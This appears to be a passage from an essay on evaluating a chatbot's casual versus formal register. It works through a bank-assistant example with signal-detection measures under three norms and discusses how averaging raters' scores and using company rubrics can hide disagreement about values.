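Precedent also gives developers a great deal of influence. Leibo and colleagues describe a chatbot's manner as a deliberate design choice. If a few companies choose similar voices, users will get used to them and may then find anything else strange. Researchers who later survey those users could mistake a preference the companies created for an independent reason to have chosen those voices.

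### The same replies under different norms

The norm we choose can change which fault we find in a model. Suppose a bank's assistant receives 100 messages from chatty customers with trivial questions, 100 from chatty customers reporting a theft, and 100 from customers who write formally. It answers casually to 80 messages in the first group, 70 in the second and 10 in the third.

| Norm | Where a casual reply fits | H | F | d′ | c | Unsuitable replies |
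|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the customer | All chatty customers | .75 | .10 | 2.0 | +0.3 | 60 |
| Write as a clerk would | Chatty customers with trivial questions | .80 | .40 | 1.1 | −0.3 | 100 |
| Keep a plain machine manner | Nowhere | – | .53 | – | – | 160 |

The assistant distinguishes the situations well and is slightly too reserved by the standard of the customers' own style, but it distinguishes them much less well and is slightly too casual by the standard of what a clerk would do. Testers using these two standards would disagree about whether it should reply casually more or less often, even though they judged the same replies. If casual replies are never suitable, there is no hit rate, so sensitivity can't be calculated, and the developer just has to make the assistant stop replying casually.

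Averaging the raters' opinions can hide this conflict. If half of them give a joke 8 out of 9 for appropriateness and the other half give it 0, the average of 4 looks like mild indifference. Pitis and colleagues suggest that some of the disagreement may disappear when raters learn who is asking and why. Any remaining disagreement is a difference in taste or values, which more facts about the situation won't remove.

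A company can get more consistent verdicts by giving raters a rubric. Leibo and colleagues compare such raters to jurors, who apply the law whether or not they like it. But the raters' agreement then shows only that they understood the company's rubric, not that the assistant's users share the norms in it.
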